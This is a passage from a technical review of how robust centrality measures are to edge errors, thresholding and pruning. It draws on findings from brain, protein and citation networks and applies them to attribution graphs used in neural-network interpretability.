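- Overlap compares only the top of the two lists, often the top 10%. Frantz, Cataldo and Carley (2009), in *Robustness of centrality measures under uncertainty*, calculate it as a Jaccard similarity. Two top-ten lists with eight nodes in common therefore score 8/12, or 0.67.

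### Random missing and false edges

Platig, Ott and Girvan (2013), in *Robustness of Network Measures to Link Errors*, damaged two kinds of graph with 2,500 nodes each. One was a random graph with a mean degree of 6. The other was a "scale-free" graph with a mean degree of 4 and a few very large hubs. They deleted between 0 and 100% of the true edges, added up to the same number of false ones, and averaged the results over 25 runs. They tested degree, betweenness and dynamical importance, which is the relative drop in the graph's largest eigenvalue when a node disappears. (Dynamical importance is undefined on attribution graphs, where every eigenvalue is zero.)

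On the random graph, the correlation between scores from the true and damaged graphs fell steadily for all three measures, and generally faster with missing edges than with false ones. On the scale-free graph, the correlation hardly fell until about 70% of the edges were missing. But the overlap of the top 10% dropped substantially on both graphs, so whether the scale-free graph seemed more robust depended on how agreement was measured.

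A short calculation shows why. In the approximation that Platig and colleagues use for missing edges, each edge disappears with probability $\delta$. The correlation between a node's true degree and its remaining degree is then

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{(1-\delta)\,v}{(1-\delta)\,v+\delta}},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the degrees divided by their mean. In a sparse random graph $v$ is about 1, so losing 30% of the edges gives a correlation of 0.84. If hubs raise $v$ to 25, the correlation is 0.99. The hubs still stand far above the rest after losing 30% of their edges, and this keeps the correlation high. The top 10%, however, contains 250 nodes, most of which aren't large hubs. Near the cutoff, many nodes have almost the same degree, and losing one or two edges decides which of them make the list.

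The formula also fits a result in *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data* (Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt, 2006), which deleted and added nodes and edges in random graphs of varying size and density. Accuracy declined smoothly as errors increased, and in much the same way for all the centrality scores. Dense graphs were the most robust to every kind of error except missing edges, for which sparse graphs did better. In a random graph where half of all pairs have an edge, $v$ is 0.5, and losing 30% of the edges gives a correlation of 0.73 instead of 0.84. Unpruned attribution graphs can be at least this dense, although their edges are far from random.

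False edges can raise the agreement. Platig and colleagues added them either evenly across all unconnected pairs or mostly between nodes that already had many edges. Suppose a sparse random graph has lost half its edges, which gives a degree correlation of 0.71. By their approximations, adding the same number of false edges evenly lowers the correlation to 0.50, while adding them in proportion to degree raises it to 0.82, because the false edges then follow the property that the score measures. Chance edges in a co-occurrence graph follow frequency instead, so they would support a degree ranking only to the extent that frequent features really have more connections.

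Evenly spread errors also tend to raise low degrees and lower high ones. With 30% of edges missing and the same number of false ones added, a node with one true edge in the random graph would have 2.5 edges on average, and a node with 20 would have 15.8. The hub is still easy to recognize, but many weakly connected nodes look more important than they are.

Frantz and colleagues repeated the experiment of Borgatti and colleagues on 622,719 pairs of true and damaged graphs, with five types of graph, 25 to 100 nodes, and error levels from 1% to 50%. Error level and graph type had about equally strong effects on whether the node with the highest degree kept its place. Compared with a random graph, the odds that it did were 2.3 times as high in graphs with a densely connected core and a sparse periphery, and 0.4 times as high in "small-world" graphs, which start from a ring where every node has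 the same number of neighbours. The top node in a small-world graph probably has only slightly more edges than the others, so a few errors can displace it.

Studies disagree on whether hubs generally make rankings more reliable. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement error in network data*, found that scores tended to be less resistant to most errors in networks with more skewed degrees and more clustering (the tendency of a node's neighbours to be connected to each other). This seems to contradict the high correlations that Platig and colleagues found, though not their results for the top 10%. Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024) address such conflicts in the review *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*. They define robustness as one property of a model being insensitive to one set of perturbations. A claim that PageRank is robust, for instance, is incomplete unless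 it specifies the type of graph, the type of error and the measure of agreement.

Martin and Niemeyer treated real networks as error-free and then damaged them 500 times for each type of error. The table shows the resulting average chance that a pair of nodes keeps its order when the errors amount to 30% of the edges. The jazz network has 198 nodes and 2,742 edges, and the protein network has 1,458 nodes and 1,948 edges.

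| Network | Error | Degree | PageRank | Eigenvector | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | Edges missing at random | 96% | 93% | 95% | 90% |
| Jazz | Edges missing, mostly at high-degree nodes | 95% | 93% | 94% | 92% |
| Jazz | False edges | 96% | 92% | 94% | 80% |
| Protein | Edges missing at random | 96% | 83% | 76% | 91% |
| Protein | Edges missing, mostly at high-degree nodes | 97% | 86% | 63% | 90% |
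| Protein | False edges | 95% | 82% | 84% | 86% |

Degree was the most reliable score in every row, but the measure overstates its reliability by leaving out ties. Nodes in the protein network have fewer than three edges on average, so a large share of the pairs are tied on degree. Eigenvector centrality did well on the dense jazz network but was close to chance on the sparse protein network when the missing edges were concentrated at high-degree nodes.

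Betweenness was especially vulnerable to false edges. In the jazz network, false edges amounting to 10% of the total lowered its figure to 82%, a larger drop than deleting 30% of the edges caused. This is probably because one false edge can create a shortcut for many pairs of nodes, while a missing edge in a dense network usually leaves other paths of similar length.

Outside a simulation, the true graph is unknown, so Martin and Niemeyer propose estimating reliability by adding more of the same kind of error to the observed graph. A researcher who thinks that 10% of the edges are missing would delete another 10% and measure how much the ranking changes. At this error level, the estimates for PageRank were accurate for nearly all the real networks and types of error, but estimates for other scores were less consistent. Trying to correct the graph first, for example by adding random edges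 to replace missing ones, rarely gave good estimates on real networks. Both methods require the researcher to know what kind of error occurred.

### Missing groups of nodes

Nodes can also go missing in groups. A transcoder may have no features for a whole topic, or pruning may remove all the weak features that together represent one concept. Martin (2017), in *The impact of partially missing communities on the reliability of centrality measures*, simulated this on graphs of 1,000 nodes divided into communities, which are groups with many internal edges. The simulation removed between 2.5% and 50% of the nodes one at a time. It chose the community of the next node with a probability proportional to

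$$(1 + \text{number already missing from the community})^{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, missing nodes have no tendency to cluster. With $\lambda = 2$, a community that has lost nine nodes is 100 times as likely to lose the next one as a community that has lost none.

Losing whole groups of nodes generally changed the ranking of the remaining nodes less than losing scattered nodes did. For random graphs with 25 strong communities and 30% of the nodes missing, Martin's fitted model gives a Kendall's tau for degree of 0.65 when the missing nodes are not clustered and 0.76 when they are ($\lambda = 2$). For eigenvector centrality, the values are 0.56 and 0.68. Clustered losses probably do less damage because nodes in the same community are mostly connected to each other, so the remaining nodes in other communities lose fewer edges.

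The benefit was much smaller in graphs with hubs and communities of unequal size, where some scores became less reliable. Closeness, which is high for nodes with short distances to all others, fell from 0.85 to 0.81 under the same conditions. Martin also names betweenness as an exception in these graphs, but the fitted change for betweenness was close to zero.

However, Kendall's tau compares only nodes that are in both graphs. If pruning removes every feature for a concept, the remaining features may keep almost the same order, and tau will be high even though the explanation has lost that concept. A study of pruning would also need to report how many of the original top nodes were removed.

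### Small changes in edge weights

An edge can be present but have a slightly wrong weight. Segarra and Ribeiro (2014), in *Stability and Continuity of Centrality Measures in Weighted Graphs*, call a centrality score $C$ stable if

$$|C^G(x) - C^H(x)| \le K_G \sum_e |w_e - w'_e|$$

for every node $x$ and every graph $H$ that has the same edges as $G$ but different weights. The sum adds up the differences between the old weights $w_e$ and the new weights $w'_e$. The constant $K_G$ may depend on $G$ but not on $H$. A very small change in the weights can then make only a very small change in any node's score.

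Strength is stable with a constant of 1, because a node's total cannot change by more than the weights do. Closeness is based on a node's summed distance to all others, for which the constant is the number of nodes. For eigenvector centrality, the constant is 4 divided by the gap between the two largest eigenvalues, so the guarantee is weak when the gap is small. This happens, for example, when a hub is near the critical degree at which it begins to dominate the ranking, because the eigenvalues of the hub and the rest of the graph are then almost equal.

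No constant multiple of the change in edge weights bounds the change in betweenness. Segarra and Ribeiro prove this with an eight-node graph in which an arbitrarily small change in weights lowers one node's score from 9 to 0. A small change can have the same effect in a small attribution graph with two nearly equal routes. Suppose ten embeddings feed feature $A$, which feeds $B$ and $C$. $B$ and $C$ both feed $D$, which feeds ten outputs. The edges $A \to B$, $B \to D$ and $A \to C$ have a weight of 10, and $C \to D$ has a weight of 9.9.

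For shortest paths, the length of an edge is the reciprocal of its weight. The route from $A$ to $D$ has a length of 0.200 through $B$ and 0.201 through $C$. The ten embeddings and $A$ can each reach $D$ and the ten outputs, which makes 11 × 11 = 121 pairs. The shortest path for every pair runs through $B$, but all 121 paths switch to $C$ if the weight of the edge from $C$ to $D$ rises to 10.1.

| Score | $B$, weight 9.9 | $C$, weight 9.9 | $B$, weight 10.1 | $C$, weight 10.1 |
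|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 121 | 0 | 0 | 121 |
| Strength | 20 | 19.9 | 20 | 20.1 |
| Influence score | 0.503 | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.502 |

A 2% change in one weight reduces $B$'s betweenness from a high value to zero. With a hundred embeddings and a hundred outputs, the same change would affect 10,201 pairs. $B$ falls to the bottom of the list under betweenness, but only just behind $C$ under strength and the influence score. $B$ and $C$ can still swap places under those two measures because stability limits how much the scores change without guaranteeing that their order stays the same.

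The influence score is also stable in this sense. It lies between 0 and 1, and small changes in the absolute weights change the input shares only slightly. The constant can be large, though, when a node's total input is small, because the shares are divided by that total. If a feature has two inputs of 0.01, raising one of them to 0.02 changes its share from 50% to 67%. The same change would be negligible for a feature with a total input of 10.

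Segarra and Ribeiro generated random graphs with a mean degree of about 10 and weights between 0.5 and 1.5, then changed every weight by up to 1%. In graphs of 100 nodes, the largest change in any node's rank averaged 5.9 places for betweenness, 1.8 for strength, 2.0 for eigenvector centrality and 2.6 for closeness. The top five nodes kept their exact places in about 60% of graphs for betweenness and in roughly 75% to 95% for the other scores.

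The proposed replacement for betweenness measures how much removing a node lengthens the shortest paths between other nodes. In the example, $B$ would score only about 0.12 at first, because the route through $C$ is almost as short, and would fall to 0 after the change. On random graphs, the replacement was about as reliable as closeness, and its rankings remained similar to those of ordinary betweenness. However, it is infinite for a node like $A$, whose removal leaves no path between the embeddings and the outputs.

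They also compared strength with a version that rounds each weight down to a whole number before adding. Since the weights ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, this version counts the edges with a weight of at least 1. Small changes in the weights moved nodes further in this ranking than in the ranking by strength. A count of edges above a cutoff can therefore be unreliable even when the sum of the same weights is stable.

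### Hubs created by thresholding

The simulations so far start from a true network, but thresholding can also produce what looks like a complex network from data that has none. *Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) describes applying a cutoff as probably the most common way to turn correlations into a graph, but one with several problems. Brain imaging researchers have also had to choose a cutoff.

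Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, study a simple model in which all nodes are statistically identical. Every pair of nodes has a weight drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Two weights have a correlation of $\rho$ if their pairs share a node and 0 if they don't. One can generate such weights as

$$X_{ij} = \sqrt{1-2\rho}\; Y_{ij} + \sqrt{\rho}\,(Z_i + Z_j),$$

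where all the $Y_{ij}$ and $Z_i$ are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The value $Z_i$ raises or lowers all the weights of node $i$ together, and $Y_{ij}$ is noise that affects only one pair. The graph has an edge wherever $X_{ij}$ is at least $t$.

Before the cutoff, the sum of a node's weights follows a normal distribution, so no node is extremely far from the average. After the cutoff, the degrees have a heavy tail, meaning a few nodes have many times the average number of edges. The graphs also contain many triangles and have very short paths between nodes, but they lack other typical properties of real networks. They have no communities, and their clustering vanishes as the number of nodes grows.

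Both correlation and thresholding are necessary for the heavy tail. If $\rho$ is zero, the graph is an ordinary random graph whose nodes have similar degrees. A calculation with 1,000 nodes and $\rho = 0.25$ shows the effect of the cutoff by comparing a typical node ($Z = 0$) with one at $Z = 3$, a value that about one node in 740 exceeds.

| Cutoff $t$ | Mean degree | Expected degree at $Z = 0$ | Expected degree at $Z = 3$ |
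|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 957 |
| 2.33 | 10 | 3.6 | 170 |

Both rows use the same data. The exceptional node has about twice the mean degree with the lower cutoff and 17 times the mean with the higher one. Its weights are higher than average, so its top rank isn't an artifact of the cutoff. But the higher cutoff makes a moderate difference look like a separate class of hub. In this example, the hub's degree exceeds 110, the level at which a single hub would dominate eigenvector centrality in a random graph with the same mean degree.

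In a co-occurrence graph, $Z$ could be a feature's frequency, which raises the raw counts of all the feature's pairs at once. In an attribution graph, a source's activation does the same for all its outgoing edges. So a heavy-tailed degree distribution after thresholding is weak evidence that a model has a few special hub features. Comparing each feature's degree with the sum of its edge weights before thresholding would show how much of the difference between features the cutoff created.

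Cantwell and colleagues fitted the model to a high-school friendship network, a network of scientific co-authors and a protein network by choosing $t$ and $\rho$ to match the mean and variance of each network's degrees. The model roughly reproduced the full degree distributions, but the real networks were generally more clustered than the simulated ones. The model does not apply directly to thresholded correlations, because it ignores constraints that a table of correlations must satisfy. For instance, if two features each correlate strongly with a third, they must also correlate with each other to some extent. The resulting false edges complete triangles. Platig and colleagues mention these edges as a common problem in gene networks but leave them out of their simulations.

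### Random errors and pruning

*Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data* (Shvydun, 2025) criticizes earlier simulations for making random changes, which may be meaningless for real networks. The objection applies strongly to pruning, because pruning is not random. Suppose feature $P$ has 50 edges of weight 0.1 and feature $Q$ has four edges of weight 1, so $P$ has the greater strength, 5 against 4. Deleting half the edges at random would leave $P$ ahead on average, with 2.5 against 2. Deleting all edges with weights below 0.5 would instead remove every edge of $P$ and none of $Q$.

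Random errors also tend to average out. Repeating a random deletion gives a range of results, which Borgatti and colleagues suggest could be used to put confidence intervals around centrality scores. A cutoff removes the same weak edges each time it is applied to a graph, so it always disadvantages features that act through many weak edges. An interval based on random deletion would miss this bias.

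In circuit tracing, the influence score usually decides which nodes stay. If a researcher then ranks the remaining nodes by their original scores, the top of the list and the order of the nodes cannot change, so this agreement is no evidence that pruning was harmless. Recomputing the scores after pruning can inflate some of them. Suppose a feature receives 30% of its input from one source and 1% from each of 70 others. If pruning removes the 70 small inputs and the researcher normalizes the rest, the first source's share rises to 100%. Moving the removed inputs to an error node avoids this inflation as long as they do not cancel each other out.

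Even before pruning, attribution graphs lack the edges that would explain attention. This affects features that influence attention but may not affect others, so deleting 10% or 30% of edges at random simulates the loss poorly. Most of the simulated graphs also differ from attribution graphs in having undirected, unweighted edges. When an edge is deleted, an undirected graph often has another path between two nodes, but a layered graph without loops, such as an attribution graph, may have none.

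None of the simulations described here used attribution graphs. A direct test could treat an unpruned attribution graph as the truth and compare two versions of it, one pruned by influence score and one with the same number of edges deleted at random. The overlap of the top nodes and the share of node pairs that keep their order would show whether pruning distorts a centrality score more than random deletion does. This test would measure only agreement with the unpruned graph, which has errors of its own.

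## What brain, protein and citation networks have taught

Simulations can show how far errors move a ranking, but not whether the top-ranked nodes in a real graph matter. Researchers who study brains, yeast cells and citations between papers have faced that question for longer than those who study neural networks. In each field, they treated central nodes as important, and later work found that another property explained much of the ranking. Neural network graphs have similar properties, although a model is far easier to measure and alter than a brain or a cell.

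### Brain regions in large communities

Researchers turn functional brain imaging data into a graph by drawing an edge between two places whose activity rises and falls together. Buckner, Sepulcre and colleagues (2009), in *Cortical Hubs Revealed by Intrinsic Functional Connectivity*, mapped degree across the cortex to find hubs that might connect distinct, specialized systems. But degree counts edges within a system as well as between systems.

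In 2013, Jonathan Power and colleagues argued that a node's degree in a brain correlation network largely follows the size of its community, because regions in the same community tend to correlate with one another. Suppose every node has edges to 60% of the other nodes in its community and none to the rest of the graph. A node then has about 59 edges in a community of 100 nodes, but only about 11 in a community of 20. Every node in the larger community has a higher degree than every node in the smaller one, although none of them links two communities. Power and colleagues concluded that earlier studies may have found parts of large systems instead of critical nodes.

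They proposed two alternatives. One uses the participation coefficient,

$$P_i = 1 - \sum_c \left(\frac{d_{ic}}{d_i}\right)^2,$$

where $d_{ic}$ is the number of edges between node $i$ and community $c$. It is 0 for a node whose edges all lead to one community, and 0.75 for a node that divides its edges equally among four. The other looks for small volumes of the brain in which several communities meet. The two methods pointed to similar regions, which differed from the hubs that earlier studies had reported. Power, in *Defining and Describing the Functional Network Organization of the Healthy Human Brain*, a doctoral thesis, reports that a collaboration tested the resulting predictions in a large neuropsychological database and confirmed them.

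The neural network counterpart is a co-occurrence graph of SAE features. An SAE might have 200 features for biology and ten for chess. If features for the same topic tend to be active together, each biology feature has a higher degree than each chess feature only because the SAE divides biology more finely. Recording activations on more text would not remove this effect, because it isn't a measurement error.

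The participation coefficient would reduce it, but does not depend on how many edges a node has. A feature with four edges, one to each of four topics, scores the same 0.75 as a feature with 400 edges spread equally across the same four topics. A punctuation feature that appears alongside every topic would also score high. The method based on small volumes has no clear counterpart, since features don't have positions in space as brain regions do. Testing is easier in a model, because a researcher can switch off exactly one feature and run the model again on the same text, while brain injuries damage irregular areas and differ between patients.

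Brain graphs also depend on the cutoff for drawing an edge. Garrison, Scheinost and colleagues (2015), in *The (in)stability of functional brain network measures across thresholds*, measured this in scans of 100 people, using 278 brain regions. The cutoff was either a fixed correlation or a fixed percentage of the strongest correlations in each person's graph. They compared men with women, and younger with older people, at about a hundred cutoffs, and counted the regions where one group scored significantly higher at some cutoffs and significantly lower at others.

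| Regions with a reversal | Sex, fixed correlation | Sex, fixed percentage | Age, fixed correlation | Age, fixed percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Betweenness | 53 | 8 | 14 | 3 |
| Participation coefficient | 68 | 24 | 60 | 14 |

Some reversals may be due to chance, because each count covers 278 regions and many tests per region at the 5% level. Chance alone would not explain why degree has so few reversals. But a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Power and colleagues disputed degree, the most stable of the three scores, and the replacement they proposed was the least stable.

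Keeping a fixed percentage of edges gave fewer reversals for betweenness and the participation coefficient, and the rest occurred only at extreme cutoffs. This rule gives every person's graph the same number of edges, but it hides overall differences in correlation strength. Applied to attribution graphs, it would make graphs of equal size equally dense, but it might keep negligible edges on one prompt and delete substantial ones on another.

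Decisions made before applying the cutoff also affected the results. When Garrison and colleagues removed the average signal of the whole brain, the age group with higher betweenness in one region changed from older to younger people. Removing generic features before building a co-occurrence graph is a similar decision. The brain measures also varied between scans of the same people. A model's activations on a fixed text can be reproduced, so this kind of noise can't explain why centrality rankings in its graph change with the cutoff.

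### Essential proteins in yeast

Biologists can delete a yeast gene and see whether the cell survives, so they can directly compare a protein's centrality with the effect of removing it. *Lethality and centrality in protein networks* (Jeong, Mason and colleagues, 2001) made this comparison in a graph of 1,870 proteins and 2,240 physical interactions. About 21% of the proteins with at most five interactions were essential, meaning that the cell died without them, compared with about 62% of those with more than 15. Jeong and colleagues attributed the difference to the central role of highly connected proteins in linking the others.

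However, the high-degree group was only 0.7% of the proteins with known deletion effects, or about a dozen. By the same percentages, roughly 300 essential proteins had five or fewer interactions, so a list of hubs would have missed nearly all essential proteins. The reported correlation of 0.75 is also less impressive than it looks, because it relates degree to the share of essential proteins at each degree, which averages out the variation between individual proteins.

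One objection to the link between degree and essentiality was that biologists study essential proteins more and therefore record more interactions for them. Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues (2008), in *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential*, compared six yeast networks based on different kinds of evidence. The link was clear in five but weak in the sixth, a small network from a genome-wide two-hybrid screen, which tests proteins for contact without selecting the well-studied ones. *Protein-protein Interaction Networks of E. coli and S. cerevisiae are similar* reports that, in both the bacterium and the yeast, essentiality rose with degree in interactions collected from the literature and in those based on shared protein complexes, but not in two-hybrid data.

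Study bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because one of the five networks came entirely from large-scale experiments that extract protein complexes from cells, and most of the data in the original graph came from systematic two-hybrid screens. But large-scale experiments can also be biased. *Influence of Protein Abundance on High-Throughput Protein-Protein Interaction Detection* (Ivanic, Yu and colleagues, 2009) found that essential and nonessential proteins did not differ in degree in data where a protein's degree was unrelated to its abundance in the cell.

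Protein abundance corresponds to a feature's frequency in a co-occurrence graph, and study bias corresponds to selective tracing in an attribution graph. When circuit tracing follows only the most influential features of a long prompt, the others have no incoming edges in the graph, even if they have inputs in the model, so their in-degree and betweenness are zero. A ranking by either score would partly reproduce the order of tracing. Researchers can check for this by tracing a random sample of the remaining features, or all features on a short prompt, which is easier than filling the gaps in biological data.

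Recorded interactions can also affect a neural network's attributions directly. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognize breast cancer from gene activity by passing information along the edges of a known protein network. With an attribution method based on integrated gradients, four well-known cancer genes received no attribution, while their direct neighbours received the most on average. Combining several attribution methods ranked the four genes near the top and reduced the dependence on degree. But well-known cancer genes are heavily studied, so ranking them highly doesn't rule out study bias.

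Even where degree does predict essentiality, the structure of the network may not be the reason. He and Zhang (2006), in *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?*, proposed that the only reason is that proteins with more interactions have more chances to take part in an essential one. They estimated that about 3% of interactions are essential. At that rate, a protein with one interaction has a 3% chance of taking part in an essential one, while a protein with 20 has a chance of $1 - 0.97^{20}$, or 46%.

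Zotenko and colleagues tested both explanations. If hubs were essential because they hold the network together, removing essential proteins should break it up more than removing nonessential proteins with the same degrees. In one network, the largest connected part still contained 51.9% of the proteins after essential proteins were removed and 50.4% after nonessential ones were, so removing essential proteins was no more disruptive. Betweenness should also predict essentiality beyond what degree predicts, but once they controlled for degree, betweenness did not correlate significantly with essentiality in any of the six networks.

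He and Zhang's explanation implies that two proteins that don't interact should be essential or nonessential independently of each other. In the same network, Zotenko and colleagues examined 1,849 such pairs that shared at least three partners. They found 1,135 pairs in which both proteins were essential or both were nonessential, compared with about 940 expected.

Their own explanation is that essential proteins concentrate in certain modules, which are densely connected groups with a shared function. Depending on the network, 76% to 85% of the hubs in these modules were essential, compared with 13% to 35% of the other hubs. This comparison is partly circular, because they selected the modules for their high share of essential proteins. To measure this effect, they assigned essentiality at random to proteins with the same degrees and selected modules again. In one network, 70% of the hubs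 inside the modules and 51% of those outside were then essential, compared with 83% and 35% in the real data. The selection accounts for 19 of the 48 percentage points between the two groups.

Song and Singh (2013), in *From Hub Proteins to Hub Modules*, also conclude that essentiality is a property of modules. Hubs are more often essential than other proteins in most of the networks, and this part of the original claim still holds. In five of the six networks that Zotenko and colleagues studied, the top proteins by degree included a larger share of essential ones than the top proteins by any of the four more elaborate scores. Degree is therefore a reasonable first guess at which proteins are essential, although it doesn't explain why they are.

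In the brain dispute, edges within a community made degree misleading, whereas in yeast, dense connections within a module seem to account for much of the relation between degree and essentiality. *Exploiting gene deletion fitness effects in yeast to understand the modular architecture* found that proteins belonging to many complexes were no more likely to be essential than proteins in one or a few. A score that rewards connections between communities could therefore have made predictions of essentiality worse. Similarly, whether a researcher should discount edges between features on the same topic depends on whether the aim is to find features that link topics or features that the model needs.

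The yeast results suggest ablating groups of features as well as single ones. But a protein complex may stop working when any of its members is missing, while features that share a role may compensate for one another. Tests on a model can also be more detailed than the deletion data used by Zotenko and colleagues, which recorded whether yeast could grow under one set of conditions. Researchers can measure the size of an ablation's effect on any prompt.

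### Old papers in citation networks

A random walker who follows citations always moves to older papers, so PageRank tends to favour them. Mariani, Medo and Zhang (2015), in *Ranking nodes in growing networks*, studied when this makes the ranking fail. In their simulations, a new edge goes to node $i$ with a probability proportional to

$$(d_i^{in} + 1)\,\eta_i\, f(\text{age}_i),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the node's quality and $f$ decreases with age. Nodes also become less active as they age, meaning that they create fewer outgoing edges. PageRank did best when nodes lost their attractiveness and their activity at similar rates. If activity fell much faster, old nodes had an advantage, and if attractiveness fell much faster, recent nodes did. PageRank never matched quality better than in-degree did.

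In this simulation, good nodes were no more likely than others to link to good nodes, so the source of a link gave PageRank little useful information. Mariani and colleagues therefore tried a version in which good nodes were more likely to link to each other. PageRank could then do clearly better than in-degree, but it still did worse when the two rates were very different.

Citation networks are an extreme case, because a paper's references are fixed at publication while it can attract citations for decades. On 450,056 physics papers, PageRank had a correlation of 0.19 with an estimate of paper quality, compared with 0.49 for the citation count. However, the estimate probably favours the citation count, because it is also built from citations. It divides a paper's share of new citations by its share of existing ones and sums this ratio over time.

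A later study of nearly the same data used a more independent standard. Mariani, Medo and Zhang (2016), in *Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality*, tested how highly several scores ranked 87 papers that journal editors had chosen as milestones. They also introduced rescaled PageRank,

$$R_i = \frac{p_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the paper's PageRank, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of PageRank among roughly 1,000 papers published around the same time. A score of 2 means that a paper is two standard deviations above the average for its age.

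To test for age bias, they divided all papers into 40 equal groups by age and counted how many of each score's top 1% of papers were in each group. PageRank's top 1% included 4.6 times the expected number from the oldest group and none from the newest. Across all groups, the counts deviated from equal shares 13.9 times as much as expected by chance for PageRank, 7.0 times for citation count and 1.2 times for rescaled PageRank. Dividing each score by the average for papers of the same age did not remove the bias, because the spread of the scores relative to their average also changes with age.

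Rescaled PageRank ranked the milestone papers better than citation count did at every age, and ordinary PageRank caught up with rescaled PageRank only 15 to 18 years after publication. Results were similar for 67 papers that had led to Nobel Prizes. The earlier study strongly discouraged using PageRank for papers, while the later one found that a corrected version worked best. The studies differ partly because of the correction and partly because they judged the rankings against different standards.

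The order of layers in a neural network graph corresponds to the age of papers in a citation network. The influence score works back from the output, much as citations lead from new papers to old ones, so it can favour early layers. To correct for this, one could subtract the layer's mean score from each feature's score and divide by the layer's standard deviation. Suppose that influence has a mean of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.008 in an early layer, and a mean of 0.0005 and a standard deviation of 0.002 in a late one. An early feature with an influence of 0.020 would have a rescaled score of 2, and a late feature with an influence of 0.010 would rank above it with 4.75.

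The size of the comparison group limits these scores. In a group of $n$ nodes, no node can score more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above the mean, and a node reaches that limit only when all the others have equal scores. For 1,001 papers the limit is 31.6, and the top 15 papers in the physics ranking all score between 27 and 30. Their order is therefore a poor guide to how far each one stands above its contemporaries. In a graph with 200 features per layer, the limit would be 14.1. Token position also affects influence, but comparing only the 20 features at the same layer and position would lower the limit to 4.4 and make the averages unreliable.

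The correction also assumes that every age group contains the same proportion of important papers. Mariani and colleagues warn that this may not hold in larger collections, where the total number of papers can grow faster than the number of important ones. The assumption is even less certain for layers, because nothing requires a model to spread its important features evenly across them. Older papers also benefit from having more time to collect citations, whereas a single run of the model determines all the edges of an attribution graph.

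Citation researchers can't remove a paper from history and observe the effect on physics, so they have to rely on expert opinion or prizes to test their scores. In a neural network, researchers can ablate features from every layer and check whether the original or the rescaled scores better predict the effects.

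## What changes when a circuit graph is pruned or rebuilt

Researchers can rebuild a neural network's graph with a different cutoff, new prompts or a newly trained SAE. If a node's rank changes each time, the rank reflects these choices at least as much as it reflects the model.

### Default cutoffs and degree

To prune a graph, circuit tracing first ranks the nodes by influence score and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. It then scores the edges between the remaining nodes and keeps the top ones until they account for 98% of the total edge score. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to preserve important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, depending on the length of the prompt.

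The average degree therefore falls about 50-fold. For example, a graph with 4,700 nodes and five million edges would shrink to 470 nodes and 10,000 edges, and its average degree would drop from about 2,100 to 43. A node's degree in the pruned graph depends heavily on the rule for choosing which edges to keep.

That rule favours influential nodes. The score of an edge from $s$ to $t$ is

$$e_{s \to t} = A_{ts}\, v_t,$$

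where $A_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$, recalculated on the remaining nodes, and $v_t$ is the influence score of $t$ (or its probability, if $t$ is an output). A feature's input shares sum to 1, so the scores of the edges that enter it add up to its influence. The scores of the edges that leave it also add up to its influence, because a feature has influence only through its targets. If the weakest surviving edge has a score of $c$, a feature with influence $v$ can therefore have at most $v/c$ incoming and $v/c$ outgoing edges.

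With $c = 0.0001$, a feature with an influence of 0.001 can keep up to ten edges in each direction, while one with an influence of 0.03 can keep up to 300. Every hub in the pruned graph must then have a high influence score, even if many less influential features had just as many edges before pruning. If a researcher finds that the hubs of a pruned graph are also influential, this is partly a result of the pruning rule. Computing centrality scores on the unpruned graph and using the pruned one only for display avoids this problem.

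The published pseudocode also returns the pruned graph with normalized absolute weights instead of the original ones. If someone computes strength on that graph, every feature's incoming weights sum to at most 1, however active the feature was, and the signs are lost.

### The same cutoff on different graphs

The 80% rule fixes the share of influence kept, but the number of nodes kept depends on how evenly the influence is spread. If ten nodes hold 8% each, the rule keeps those ten and drops a node that holds 1%. If 100 nodes hold 1% each, it keeps 80 of them.

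The diffusion-model study *DifFRACT* shows this difference. With the same 80% rule, the median graph keeps 310 of 900 nodes when the target is an image feature, but 493 of 1,010 when it is a text feature. The paper attributes this to a few image features holding much of the influence, while text features share it more evenly. The median number of edges falls from 272,805 to 16,297 for image targets and from 421,750 to 61,240 for text targets. Pruning therefore exaggerates the difference in average degree between the two kinds of graph. By these medians, the average degree in a text graph is about 1.4 times that in an image graph before pruning and 2.4 times afterwards.

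Within each graph, *DifFRACT* ranks image and text features separately. Text features are concentrated in early layers and image features in deep ones, so a single ranking could remove all features of one kind from some layers. But with separate rankings, pruning can keep a text feature that has less influence than an image feature it removes. The size of the pruned graph also depends on how many features the researcher traced. On 30 targets, raising the limit from 500 to 1,500 traced features increased the average pruned graph from 317 to 652 nodes under the same 80% rule.

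One way to measure the damage from pruning is to check whether the edges into the target still add up to the value they should explain. Pruning raised the average gap between the two from 7.9% to 12.4% for image targets and from 5.1% to 9.1% for text targets. On some targets the gap narrowed because removing edges happened to offset an earlier error, so a small gap doesn't prove that pruning kept every important edge.

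The cutoff can also change which layers seem to matter. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) extracted subgraphs of 26 sizes from ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using up to 5,000 short texts per model. Their method starts at the output and repeatedly adds the available edge with the largest share of its target's input. With about 0.1% of all edges, the subgraph could recover the model's most likely next token. With 1%, it recovered 40% to 60% of the probability. The small subgraphs consisted mostly of nodes in early layers, while the larger ones added later layers and increasingly many attention heads. A researcher who stops at 0.1% could conclude that early layers matter most, while one who keeps 5% would see a larger role for late attention heads. Part of the early-layer pattern may come from the search method. The residual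 stream often outweighs any single update to it, so a search that selects the largest shares can follow the stream quickly to the early layers.

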